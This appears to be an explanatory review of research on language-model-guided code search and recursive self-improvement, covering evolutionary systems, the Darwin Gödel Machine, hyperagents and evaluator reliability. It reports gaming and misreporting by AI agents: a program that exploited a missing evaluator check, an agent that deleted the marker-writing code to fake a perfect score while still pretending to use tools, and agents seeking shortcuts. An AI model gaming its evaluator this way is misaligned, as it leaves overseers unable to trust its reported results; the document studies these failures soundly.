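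*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared this method with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. It also tested a slightly more complex method, which shows the model randomly chosen earlier programs that ran successfully, whatever their scores. The nine test problems came from the AlphaEvolve paper, and each method had a budget of $20 per problem for using Google's Gemini 2.5 models.

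Sampling from scratch matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sampling after showing the model earlier programs did so on six. The three methods were close on most problems. For example, one task is to fit 26 circles into a square without overlap and make the sum of their radii as large as possible. ShinkaEvolve reached a sum of 2.63598, sampling with earlier programs 2.63590, and sampling from scratch 2.632. The researchers could afford only one run of ShinkaEvolve per problem, so some of the wins on either side may be luck.

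AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge in its prompts, which seems to have made a large difference on one problem. The problem is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve reached 593, while both simple methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve reached 402. Gideoni and colleagues note that language models often try to construct an answer directly instead of extending known constructions.

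Simple methods also did well outside mathematics. On ten difficult optimisation tasks, with 50 programs per method, both beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. In ten machine-learning competitions with a limit of 24 hours each, the simple method that used earlier programs beat AIDE, a system built for such competitions, in six. Sampling from scratch matched or beat AIDE in only two, so learning from earlier attempts helped there.

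*CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an evolutionary system that outperformed two others, ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve (an open-source version of AlphaEvolve), on six of nine problems with matched budgets. Because all three systems are evolutionary, the result doesn't show how CodeEvolve would do against simple sampling.

### What an equal budget means

Researchers usually compare evolutionary search with simple sampling by letting both produce the same number of programs, but evolutionary search uses more tokens (the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes) per program. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) analysed 600 logged runs, with three evolutionary systems on five tasks. One evolutionary proposal used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, while one program written from scratch used between 4,000 and 6,000. The evolutionary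 prompt is longer because it contains the current program and part of the archive, and both grow during the run.

The ratio averaged 5.7, close to the factor of six in the example at the start. An evolutionary system therefore needs several times the hit rate of simple sampling to do equally well. When both methods could use the same number of tokens, evolution did better by 5% or less on 11 of the 15 combinations of task and system, slightly worse on one, and better by 23–28% on the other three.

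The choice of unit matters less here than the paper's title suggests. After the researchers removed programs that cheated, evolution's average advantage was 9% when they counted proposals and 7% when they counted tokens. On most of the tasks, evolution had only a small lead to begin with.

The figures also slightly understate what evolution can do, because the comparison ended when the researchers ran out of independent samples. Evolution was still improving at that point, while the last doubling of the number of independent samples had raised their best score by less than 4% on every task. A small gain is expected, because new best scores become rarer as independent samples accumulate.

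All three of the large wins came on the Heilbronn problem, which is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle between any three of them is as large as possible. Gideoni and colleagues also found that using earlier programs helped on this problem. Their method that did so reached 0.0365, the same as AlphaEvolve, but sampling from scratch reached only 0.0334. Editing a good program seems to keep leading to improvements here, because programs similar to a good one are often better still.

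A simple search method can use this regularity. Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, asked a model for many edits to the best program so far, switched to any edit that scored at least as well, and repeated this. On the circle problem, their method clearly beat sampling edits to the original program with the same number of answers from the model. It reached 2.635983, slightly more than AlphaEvolve's 2.635863, in under five hours on eight graphics processors. On a problem about sets of whole numbers, the two sampling methods did about equally well.

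This method is hill climbing, which has no advantage on average over all possible problems. It does better on the circle-packing problem because small changes to a good packing can improve it, but it gains nothing on the set problem, at least with that model and budget.

More elaborate rules for choosing which program to edit next may help on some problems, but no single set of rules has worked best everywhere. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 sets of rules on 12 combinations of four language models and three mathematical problems, using more than 3.1 million model answers. No fixed set was reliably better than the others across the 12 combinations. A little exploration beyond the best program could help overall, but the full OpenEvolve rules generally did worse than simpler ones.

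Gupta and colleagues also found that early progress in a run predicts its final score. This is evidence against reading the lack of a best method as the no-free-lunch theorem in practice, because the theorem weights all possible problems equally, which would make earlier scores useless as a guide. Without a best method in advance, the researchers could still choose a good one during the search. When they started several runs with different rules, stopped the weak ones and gave their budget to the rest, they did better than by committing to a randomly chosen set of rules.

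The best choice of search method can also depend on the number of runs. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, compared the same three evolutionary systems at different budgets. On a task about sending data cheaply between cloud data centres, the system that ranked last after a single run ranked first when the researchers took the best of 40 runs, so testing each system once would have led a laboratory to pick the wrong one for a large project.

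### Language models against human-designed tuning

All those comparisons had a language model on both sides. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) examines what the model itself contributes by comparing language models with human-designed tuning methods that use no knowledge of neural networks. The task was similar to the laboratory example. Each method had 24 hours on one graphics processor to improve the training of a small language model, with five minutes per trial, and the researchers ran each method three times.

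Most methods could change only 14 settings, within ranges people had chosen. Some of the language-model agents could rewrite the training code instead. The score is the number of bits the trained model uses to encode each byte of new text, so lower is better. The score was about 0.991 before tuning.

| Method | Average best score | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 0.9873 | 56% |
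| CMA-ES (human-designed) | 0.9785 | 16% |
| TPE (human-designed) | 0.9768 | 11% |
| Agent choosing settings, Qwen 27B | 0.9904 | 1% |
| Agent rewriting code, Qwen 0.8B | 0.9910 | 19% |
| Agent rewriting code, Qwen 27B | 0.9814 | 12% |
| Agent rewriting code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 | 5% |
| Hybrid of CMA-ES and Qwen 27B | 0.9763 | 15% |
| Hybrid of CMA-ES and Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 17% |

Qwen 27B and Qwen 0.8B are open models with 27 billion and 0.8 billion parameters. Claude Opus 4.6 was one of the strongest models available at the time. CMA-ES repeatedly updates its estimate of which region is most promising and which settings should change together, and uses that estimate to draw new candidates. TPE estimates where good and bad settings are likely to be and favours regions where good ones are relatively common.

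The human-designed methods beat random search easily. TPE lowered the score by about 0.014 and random search by about 0.004. Much of the difference came from avoiding crashes, since more than half of the random trials ran out of memory.

Random search in turn beat the agent that used Qwen 27B to choose settings. This agent almost never ran out of memory, but it settled early on a narrow range of settings. Two versions of another language-model method ran out of memory in 48% and 61% of trials, about as often as random search, although they could see all the earlier failures.

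Agents that rewrote the code did better. With Claude Opus 4.6, the average was 0.9770, which the paper describes as falling short of TPE's 0.9768. But the three runs with Opus had a standard deviation of 0.0027, more than ten times the gap, so the experiment doesn't show which is better. The comparison also leaves out the time the language models took to choose each trial.

The best results came from the hybrid, in which CMA-ES makes a suggestion for every trial but a language model may override it on 30% of them. In one trial, CMA-ES suggested batches of 61 examples. The language model changed this to 64, which suits the hardware better, and chose an attention pattern (which parts of the text a model uses) that needs less memory. That trial gave the best result of the run up to that point.

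The researchers also report how often each part of the hybrid found an improvement in this run. The language model proposed 88 candidates, six of which set a new record, or 6.8%. CMA-ES had 18 successes in 187 trials, or 9.6%. Although the language model had the lower success rate in this run, the hybrid beat CMA-ES alone on average and varied much less between runs. One possible reason is that CMA-ES learns from every trial, including those the language model chose. But when Qwen 27B took over 80% of the trials, the hybrid's average score was 0.9902, worse than random search.

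This result comes from one task with a small model, and stronger language models have appeared since. But it shows that a system with extensive knowledge can do worse than a simple procedure that keeps better track of its own results.

### The model, the procedure and the problem

Claude Opus 4.6 and the smallest Qwen model, Qwen 0.8B, could both propose changes that the researchers had not listed in advance. They worked with the same code, prompt and time limit, so the difference in their results comes from the model. Qwen barely lowered the score from its starting point, while Opus lowered it by about 0.014. A larger model made almost no difference for agents that could only choose from settings the researchers had listed.

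However, *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) finds that search skill is distinct from general ability, so a model that is strong in general may not search well. In the tuning experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the researchers classed as a frontier model, did no better than the open model Qwen 27B at rewriting the code. Beck and colleagues also tried training a model during the search, which improved its average program but made its best one worse. A search depends on a few exceptional candidates, and training that makes a model more consistent may make them rarer.

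The search procedure seems to matter more when less prior knowledge goes into the proposals. Without a language model, TPE gained almost four times as much as random search. When a language model proposed every program, evolution beat independent sampling by 5% or less on most tasks. Perhaps the model's first attempts already contain most of what the search would otherwise have to discover. The comparison is only suggestive, because these experiments used different tasks and scores.

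How a problem is formulated can matter more than which search method is used. After all their methods had reached 0.3521 on the uncertainty inequality, Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the problem to make it easier to optimise and to cover a wider class of functions. Every method then reached 0.3482 for the same $20. Search had improved the original bound by 0.0002, and the new formulation improved it by another 0.0039, about 20 times as much.

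People also supply knowledge in the prompt. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for the circle problem includes expert hints, such as placing larger circles in the middle and smaller ones at the edges. The system found its best-known packing in all three runs with those hints and in one of three without them.

Choosing the constraints and rewards for an AI-guided search can take longer than the search itself. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which ones would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. These experts were doing a search of their own, and they ran AlphaEvolve as part of testing each choice.

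A faulty evaluator can make a search look far better than it is. One task in Oved and colleagues' experiments was to schedule database transactions so that they finish quickly, but the evaluator did not check that a schedule included every transaction. One system found a program that scheduled only three of the 300 transactions and scored five times as much as the best independent sample. In another run, the 69 best programs all used the same trick. Once Oved and colleagues required complete schedules, the system's advantage fell from a factor of five to 2%.

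Noise can cause a similar problem without any cheating. Gideoni and colleagues had search systems design sequences of calls to a language model for solving competition mathematics problems. Each system kept the design that scored best on a small test, so some of the winners were just lucky. On problems from the following year, all the winners did worse than asking the model the same question several times and taking the most common answer. When the researchers retested promising designs more thoroughly before choosing, simple sampling found a design that did about as well as taking the most common answer.

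*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, suggests that this dependence on evaluators is widespread. It ranks evaluators by reliability, from formal proof checkers down to a model's opinion of its own work, and observes that the most convincing cases of self-improvement have the most reliable evaluators. Nearly all the experiments above come from computer code and mathematics, fields that tend to have reliable evaluators.

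In most of these experiments, people did the part that mattered most. This does not show that machines depend on human insight, because the researchers fixed the problem and the evaluator to compare search methods fairly. The experiments do not test whether a language model could have found the better formulation of the uncertainty inequality or noticed the missing check in the scheduling task.

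## Does a system that improves itself get better at improving itself?

A system can get better at a task for many rounds without getting better at finding improvements. Suppose the model that proposes changes in the laboratory succeeds once in 20 trials. If it never changes, ten improvements take 200 trials on average. If each success also raises its success rate by 10%, the tenth improvement takes about 8.5 trials and all ten take about 135. The improvements compound only in the second case, but as in the searchlight argument, the advantage disappears if the remaining improvements become rarer just as fast.

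Yampolskiy calls the first kind of self-improvement weak and the second strong. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) adopts his distinction and concludes that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong kind. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert says a fast takeoff requires each model to yield bigger improvements than the last. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects, he says it is a big leap from models getting better at some things to models getting better at building themselves.

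A direct test gives an old and a new version of the system the same starting point and budget, then compares what each produces. Researchers have run several such tests, with mixed results.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine had to prove that a rewrite was better before adopting it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system consists of coding agents that edit their own code. A coding agent is a language model plus scaffolding, which is the surrounding program that gives the model its instructions, tools and memory. The system rewrites only the scaffolding, so the language model itself stays the same throughout. It works like this:

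1. The archive starts with one simple agent, which can run commands and can view or overwrite whole files.
2. The system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few working "children".
3. A separate language model reads the records of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
4. The parent makes that change to a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
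5. The child attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the best agents on the harder benchmark attempt 200 in total.
6. Every child that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The chance of picking an agent in step 2 is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of tasks it solved and $n$ is its number of working children. An agent that solves half the tasks starts out about ten times as likely to be picked as one that solves a fifth. After nine working children, it is only about as likely as a childless agent that solves a fifth. Weak agents therefore get their turn, and some turn out to be useful ancestors. The line that led to the best agent twice passed through a child that scored worse than its parent.

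The researchers ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real problems from Python software projects, and Polyglot has shorter exercises in several languages. They also ran versions of the system with parts removed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
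| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The Polyglot scores come from the 50 tasks the system used to choose agents. On the full benchmark, the best agent solved 30.7%, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. About a third of the apparent gain was therefore specific to the selection tasks.

Many of the discovered changes are ordinary software engineering. Agents learned to replace a particular piece of text instead of rewriting a whole file, and to make several attempts and have a model choose the best one.

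The version in which the starting agent makes every edit comes closest to testing compounding. It gained 19 percentage points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, and its progress tapered off early. In the full system, where evolved agents make the edits, 51% of agents could still edit code, compared with 33% when the starting agent made them. Both results suggest that the agents got better at editing agents.

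Both versions ran for the same number of rounds, but the full system cost more. One run of it on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while a run that kept the starting agent as editor cost about $10,000. Part of the difference in cost probably comes from testing, since more of the full system's agents worked well enough to go on to the longer tests. With another $12,000, the version with the fixed editor might have closed some of the performance gap, although its early slowdown makes that less likely.

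Removing the archive did more damage than keeping the editor unchanged. Without an archive, a bad edit becomes the starting point for the next one. Much of the system's success therefore depends on how it searches, as well as on how well its agents edit.

The improvements carried over unevenly to other language models. The system had evolved its SWE-bench agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the researchers switched to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent scored 19% and the evolved agent 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the scores were 23% and 33%. The Polyglot agent, evolved with o3-mini, raised the two Claude models' scores by only about one point each (from 32.0% to 33.3% and from 35.6% to 36.8%). Perhaps most of its changes made up for weaknesses of o3-mini that the Claude models didn't share.

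### Editing the part that proposes improvements

The Darwin Gödel Machine can get better at improving itself only because its task and its method of self-improvement are both programming. If the task were writing poetry, getting better at it would not make the system better at editing its own code. The system also cannot change the instructions for diagnosing failures in step 3, which its human designers set.

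*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed both restrictions. A hyperagent is a single program in which one part does the task and another proposes changes to both parts, including itself. On Polyglot, this more general system did about as well as the original. Its accuracy at predicting whether conferences would accept research papers rose from 0% to 71% on test papers, and its score for designing rewards to train a simulated robot rose from 0.060 to 0.372. When the original improver made every change, the results were 0% and 0.213.

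The researchers then measured the improver separately. They let it generate 50 agents for a new task and recorded

$$\text{imp@50} = \text{test score of the best new agent} - \text{test score of the starting agent}$$

The improver could not change itself during this test. The task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, was new to all the improvers. The original improver had a median gain of 0.0 over five runs. Hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robot rewards gained 0.630. Transferring only the evolved improver gave 0.620, while transferring only the part that does the task gave 0.100. The evolved improvers had added records of which changes worked and notes on what to try next.

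This is good evidence that a system can get better at improving agents, but the size of the gain is misleading. The starting agent scored zero because it did not give its answers in the required format, so an improver that fixes the format immediately gets a large gain.

In a longer test that bears more directly on compounding, the researchers ran the full system on the grading task for 200 rounds, this time letting the improver keep changing. Runs that began with an evolved hyperagent reached 0.640, and runs that began with the original one reached 0.610. The evolved improver may have given the system a head start, but the final difference was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues write that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

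Other researchers have changed how the system chooses which agent to develop. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) explains, when describing the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that an agent's own score can be a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. That system rates an agent by the combined performance of all its descendants. An agent that solves 40% of tasks and has descendants that solve 55% would then rank above one that solves 45% but has only worse descendants. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) traces the idea to the biologist Huxley's notion of a clade, a common ancestor and all its descendants.

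Later systems also score higher. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports 56.7% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine's method on 60 SWE-bench tasks, and 78.3% for a system by Liu and colleagues on the same number of tasks. But both used different language models from the Darwin Gödel Machine, so their higher scores may come from a better starting model, a better way of improving, or both.

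### The ignition test

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether self-improvement compounds. The researchers work at Weco AI, which builds an AI research agent, and all the results are the company's own. Their system, AIDE², rewrites the scaffolding of a research agent. It then gives each new version a fixed budget to work on machine-learning and programming tasks, and grades the results on data the agent never sees.

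Over eight days, AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, raising the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749. The final agent also matched or beat the human-designed one on four benchmarks that were not used to choose the rewrites. One covered weather forecasting, a subject absent from the selection tasks.

The number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence that each one built on the last. A hundred blind draws from a fixed pool would produce about four new records after the first draw, and AIDE²'s three complete runs produced seven, two and four. The timing in the best run is more suggestive, because five of its seven improvements came at step 28 or later, where blind draws would average little more than one.

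During these eight days, however, the human-designed agent proposed all the rewrites, and none of the improved agents took over the editing. The researchers therefore ran what they call the ignition test. They took the best agent from the first half of the run and had it try to improve itself further. The human-designed agent also tried to improve that same agent, and each editor had three runs of 50 steps.

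The average final grades were 0.780 for the evolved editor and 0.782 for the human-designed one. The evolved editor got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, and the human-designed one after about 40. If that difference is real, the evolved editor is faster, but Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive because they had the budget for only three runs of each. The test suggests that a machine-made editor can work about as well as one that took people two years to make, but it doesn't show that the improved agent was a better editor than its predecessor.

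Gains can become too small to measure even when the scaffolding keeps changing. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) records 13 rounds of changes to the scaffolding of a small language model, with two proposals per round. The first three rounds raised the score from 0.156 to 0.204, 0.221 and 0.225. The last gain was about one attempt out of the 192 used to measure it. The next two rounds produced no accepted changes. Later changes to the agent's tools helped, so there were still improvements to find.

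### Four rounds of training without people

All these systems leave the language model itself unchanged. In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues at Amazon (2026) applied a similar loop to post-training, which adapts a model to particular tasks after its initial training on general text. They report one campaign, in which they entered a public competition on logic puzzles using Nvidia's 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model. Nobody has yet repeated the campaign.

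In each round, eight agents started from the same human-checked training code. One measured the baseline and the other seven tried different changes to the data or training method. Another agent then studied the results and rewrote the search plan for the next round. No person intervened between the setup and the final submission.

| Round | Internal score | Competition score | Main strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
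| 0 | 0.79 | 0.80 | Human-written baseline |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | Stabilise the training method |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 | Combine changes and measure noise |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 | Raise the internal score |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 | Rebalance the data, even if the internal score falls |

The final 0.86 was close to the best human entry's 0.87 and placed eighth among roughly 4,000 entries.

In round 3, the agents found ways to do much better on equation puzzles, which had looked like the model's main weakness. The internal score jumped, but the competition score barely moved. When another agent reduced the amount of training on those puzzles, the internal score fell but the competition score did not. The system concluded that the internal score had stopped tracking the target. It then looked for changes that would help in the competition even if they lowered the internal score.

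Shi and colleagues present this as discovery because the system changed what it counted as evidence. The system did revise its search plan, but people had supplied what it needed to notice the problem. They had written a permanent rule that the competition score takes priority, and the system read the public leaderboard every round. The score of 0.86 may slightly overstate the system's performance, since the system had used that score to guide its search. The gain after the change of strategy was only 0.01, and random variation between training runs had already made small gains in this campaign hard to trust.

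The gains did not grow from round to round either. The competition score rose by 0.02, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01. The newly trained model also did not take over the research, so the campaign automated only one step of recursive self-improvement.

### Comparisons with human researchers

AI systems do best against people when the goal is a single number. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asks each new model to speed up the code that trains a small language model. By its own figures, the average speed-up was about 3 times in May 2025 and 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a 4-times speed-up. The newer models are clearly much better at this part of AI research. But speed can be measured almost perfectly, and the models don't have to decide what to work on.

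Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, described in a 2026 report, worked on a more open-ended problem that still had a numerical score. The problem was how to train a strong model using labels from a weaker one, a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The score was the share of the performance gap between the two models that a method closed. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in a week, and a team of Claude agents closed 97% after five more days. These are also the company's own figures, and the method gave no statistically significant gain when Anthropic tried it on one of its production models. Some agents also looked for shortcuts, including one that stopped using the weaker model's labels after noticing that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right.

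AI agents did worse in an outside test that had no single target number. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly. The agents failed on judgement, which speed tests and leaderboards don't measure. However, two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and authors who have already answered a question may be reluctant to accept a different answer.

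### Why the evaluator sets the limit

A self-improving system keeps whatever its evaluator scores highest, including candidates that score well by mistake. Suppose an evaluator's score is the true gain from a change plus a random error, where both follow a bell curve around zero and are independent. If a change scores $s$, its expected true gain is

$$s\times\frac{V_g}{V_g+V_e}$$

where $V_g$ is the variance of the true gains and $V_e$ is the variance of the errors. If the two variances are equal, a change that seems to add two points adds one on average. Once the easy improvements are gone and the typical true gain is half as large, $V_g$ is a quarter of what it was, and the same two points are worth only 0.4. The system can therefore keep reporting new records while it makes less and less progress. A better evaluator reduces $V_e$ and lets the system detect smaller improvements.

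Mistakes also build up, because each accepted version becomes the starting point for the next. The Weco researchers warn that one false improvement can derail everything that follows it.

Errors that a system can exploit are worse than random ones, since a stronger search is more likely to find them. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to stop agents from pretending to have used a tool. The evaluator detected pretence by looking for special markers in the agents' records. One agent had been told not to change the markers, but it removed the code that wrote them and got a perfect score while still pretending. The researchers had hidden the evaluator's code from the agents, and they report that such cheating was more common when the code was visible.

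But self-improvement doesn't always increase cheating. Srikanth and colleagues tested their agents on speeding up low-level code for graphics processors, and measured how often a speed-up in the test didn't carry over to real training. The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 32% for the final one, compared with 39% for the human-designed agent. AIDE² selected agents using hidden data, so tricks that improved only the visible score didn't help an agent get selected. The researchers can't tell which rewrites caused the drop.

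With no outside evaluator, improvement often stops or reverses. Chen and colleagues cite Huang and others, who found that language models mostly cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying can make their answers worse. They also describe a study in which nine language models repeatedly revised literary translations. Revision made the translations more fluent, but it improved their faithfulness to the original less reliably. The models moved the text towards their own style instead of fixing its errors.

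### Learning without outside information

The strongest case for self-improvement in a closed system comes from Tom Schaul of Google DeepMind, in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024). A closed system gets no new information from outside while it learns. Schaul argues that it can still master any desired ability under three conditions:

- Its feedback is informative enough and agrees with what an outside observer wants.
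- Its experience covers a broad enough range of situations.
- It has enough capacity and computing power.

Self-play in chess shows how this can work. The rules supply correct feedback after every game, and the program generates new positions by playing. Zhang and colleagues note that self-play produced superhuman chess and Go programs, although people had designed the learning algorithm and it never changed. For language, Schaul proposes many narrow "language games", each with its own scoring rule. He assumes the third condition holds to study the other two, and recognises that feedback may drift from what people want. His argument gives conditions for success but doesn't show that a system working with language can meet them indefinitely.

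Hector Zenil argued in 2026 that training on one's own output must eventually degrade a model. He treats training as a repeated process in which each model learns to imitate a finite sample, and the share of outside data in that sample shrinks towards zero. Under those assumptions, the model loses variety and its representation of the world drifts at random.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 sentences, the next model learns only from those, and so on. An expression that appears in one sentence in 1,000 has about a 37% chance of being absent from the next sample, and once it is gone, no later model can learn it. In this simple version, the loss of variety is certain in the long run, but larger samples slow it down. With 1,000 sentences per round, the chance that two randomly chosen sentences differ falls by a thousandth per round on average, so it halves after about 693 rounds. With a billion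 sentences per round, halving would take nearly 700 million rounds.

Real training can deteriorate much sooner, because models make errors besides missing rare examples. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026), a model that trained repeatedly on its own data improved at first, then reliably lost accuracy unless a stopping rule ended the training. Research cited by Zhang, Yuan and Zhang found that even a very small share of machine-generated data can keep a model from improving as its training set grows.

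Schaul and Zenil make different assumptions about feedback. In Zenil's basic process, each model imitates whatever the previous one produced, good or bad. If a proof checker discards the wrong proofs first, the remaining ones are better than the model's average output, and training on them can improve it. Zenil replies that the same drift eventually returns if the checker is imperfect. Whether it does depends on how often the checker is wrong and whether the model learns to exploit its mistakes, so his argument is stronger for essays than for formal proofs.

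Neither argument applies directly to the Darwin Gödel Machine, hyperagents or AIDE². All three took their scores from tasks people had prepared, and none trained their language models on the models' own output.

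## Must a learner have built-in knowledge to predict what people do?

A learner needs some inductive bias to predict anything, but that bias does not have to be knowledge about people. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) quotes a slogan that conflates the two, "there is no learning without bias, there is no learning without knowledge". The no-free-lunch theorems support only the first half. If the second half were true of human behaviour, a self-improving system would depend on people to supply whatever it could not learn about them.

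In a 1998 experiment by the psychologist Amanda Woodward, infants of five and nine months watched a hand repeatedly reach for a ball on the left instead of a toy bear on the right. The experimenters then swapped the toys. The infants looked longer when the hand reached left for the bear than when it reached right for the ball. Infants tend to look longer at things they don't expect, so these infants had apparently expected the hand to reach for the ball.

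Both "she wants the ball" and "she reaches to the left" fit everything the infants had seen, so the reaches alone gave them no reason to prefer either rule. Their preference for the first must have come from evolution, from their first months of watching people, or from both.

### What a preference for short rules could do

In principle, a learner that knows nothing about people can manage with a general preference for short rules. Suppose it considers every rule that a program can express and gives a rule of $k$ bits a weight of $2^{-k}$. It predicts whatever the rules with more than half the weight predict, and discards each rule that turns out wrong. Every mistake then removes at least half of the remaining weight. The weights add up to at most 1 at the start, and the true rule always keeps its own. After $M$ mistakes,

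$$2^{-k} \le 2^{-M}, \quad\text{so}\quad M \le k$$

where $k$ is now the length of the true rule. A learner born with a 1,000-bit rule about people would make no mistakes, and this learner would make at most 1,000, however long it went on. A similar bound holds for rules that give probabilities, which is the kind that people would require.

The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters of two bits each, so any knowledge about people that evolution has encoded in it fits into roughly 6.2 billion bits. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 language models on about 15 trillion tokens. The comparison is loose, because a genome does nothing without a cell, but it suggests that data could replace built-in knowledge.

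But no real computer has time to check every program, so a practical learner has to find a good rule some other way.

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* claims to prove that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable, meaning that no method could do it in a reasonable time. The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, in which a learner samples questions and answers from some source and has to decide whether a short, fast program could get every answer right or whether no short program does better than chance. The problem is intractable for arbitrary sources, and the paper argues that a method for learning to behave like a person could be used to solve it.

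Michael Guerzhoy replied in 2024 that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data, and that any analysis must account for the learner's inductive bias. Human behaviour is one particular source of data, and a method that fails on arbitrary sources can still do well on it.

### Grammar and Gold's theorem

The best-known argument for built-in knowledge concerns language, which is a kind of human behavior. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children learn the same grammar even though they hear too little to determine which grammar is right. He called this the poverty of the stimulus. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, English speakers move the second "is" to the front. A simpler rule, "move the first 'is'", works for most of the questions a child hears, but here it gives "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" In a 1987 experiment, Stephen Crain and Mineharu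 Nakayama prompted children aged three to five to ask such questions, and the children made other mistakes but did not make this kind.

Nativists, who hold that much of the mind is innate, often also cite a theorem that E. Mark Gold published in 1967. Gold's learner hears grammatical sentences one at a time and guesses the language after each one. Every sentence of the language eventually appears, but nobody tells the learner which sentences are ungrammatical. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, it always makes the same correct guess. Gold proved that no learner can succeed on every language in a class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one.

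For example, suppose one language allows "very good" with at most one "very", another allows at most two, and so on, and a final language allows any number. A speaker repeats the one-"very" sentence until the learner guesses the first language, which it must eventually do because that language could be the true one. The speaker then adds sentences with two "very"s until the learner changes its guess, then three, and so on forever. Every sentence of the unlimited language eventually appears, but the learner keeps changing its guess.

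Gold's result assumes that the speaker can present sentences in the worst possible order for the learner. If speakers instead used four or more "very"s in 1% of their sentences, at random, the chance of hearing none in 1,000 sentences would be about one in 23,000, so hearing none would be evidence that the language doesn't allow them. James Horning proved in 1969 that a learner who prefers simple grammars can learn a broad class of them from such random samples. Gold also showed that corrections make much larger classes learnable.

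Alexander Clark raises a different objection in *Unsupervised Language Acquisition*. Even if children can learn only some languages, they need not know which ones. Every learning program has limits, but it contains no knowledge of them. Clark also says that people who argue from Gold's theorem haven't identified a class of languages that meets its requirements. He sets the no-free-lunch theorems aside because they apply equally to every subject, so they can't show that language or people need special treatment.

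### Core knowledge and instinct

The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke bases her case for built-in knowledge on experiments with infants. *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (Marcus, 2018) quotes an email in which she lists at least six systems of "core knowledge", covering objects, agents and their intentions, social beings, number, and two kinds of geometry. The system for agents includes what an agent can see and the drawbacks and benefits of its actions, but not communication or cooperation. Spelke doubts there are many more systems, because the more there were, the more information an infant would need to work out which one to use.

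Five-month-old infants have already watched people for five months, so experiments like Woodward's can't show that this knowledge is innate. Newborn animals provide better evidence. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, cites research in which newly hatched chicks appeared to recognise faces and to tell the movement of living things from other movement. But picking out living things is a much more limited ability than understanding what they want.

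In *Can an Organism Adapt Itself to Unforeseen Circumstances?*, Alexey Melkikh argues for an extreme form of nativism. He models an organism as having a fixed stock of internal patterns and actions. If what it senses matches one of the patterns, it carries out an action it already had; otherwise it does nothing. He concludes that all behaviour is innate, in people as well as animals, and that experience only selects among existing programs.

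He explains practice in the same way. Animals need repetition because each look at the world contains errors, and more looks reduce them. Suppose the errors from one look carry a penalty of 16 units, and $n$ looks reduce it to $16/\sqrt{n}$. If each look also adds a penalty of one unit, the total is lowest at four looks. After that, the animal starts a program it has had since birth.

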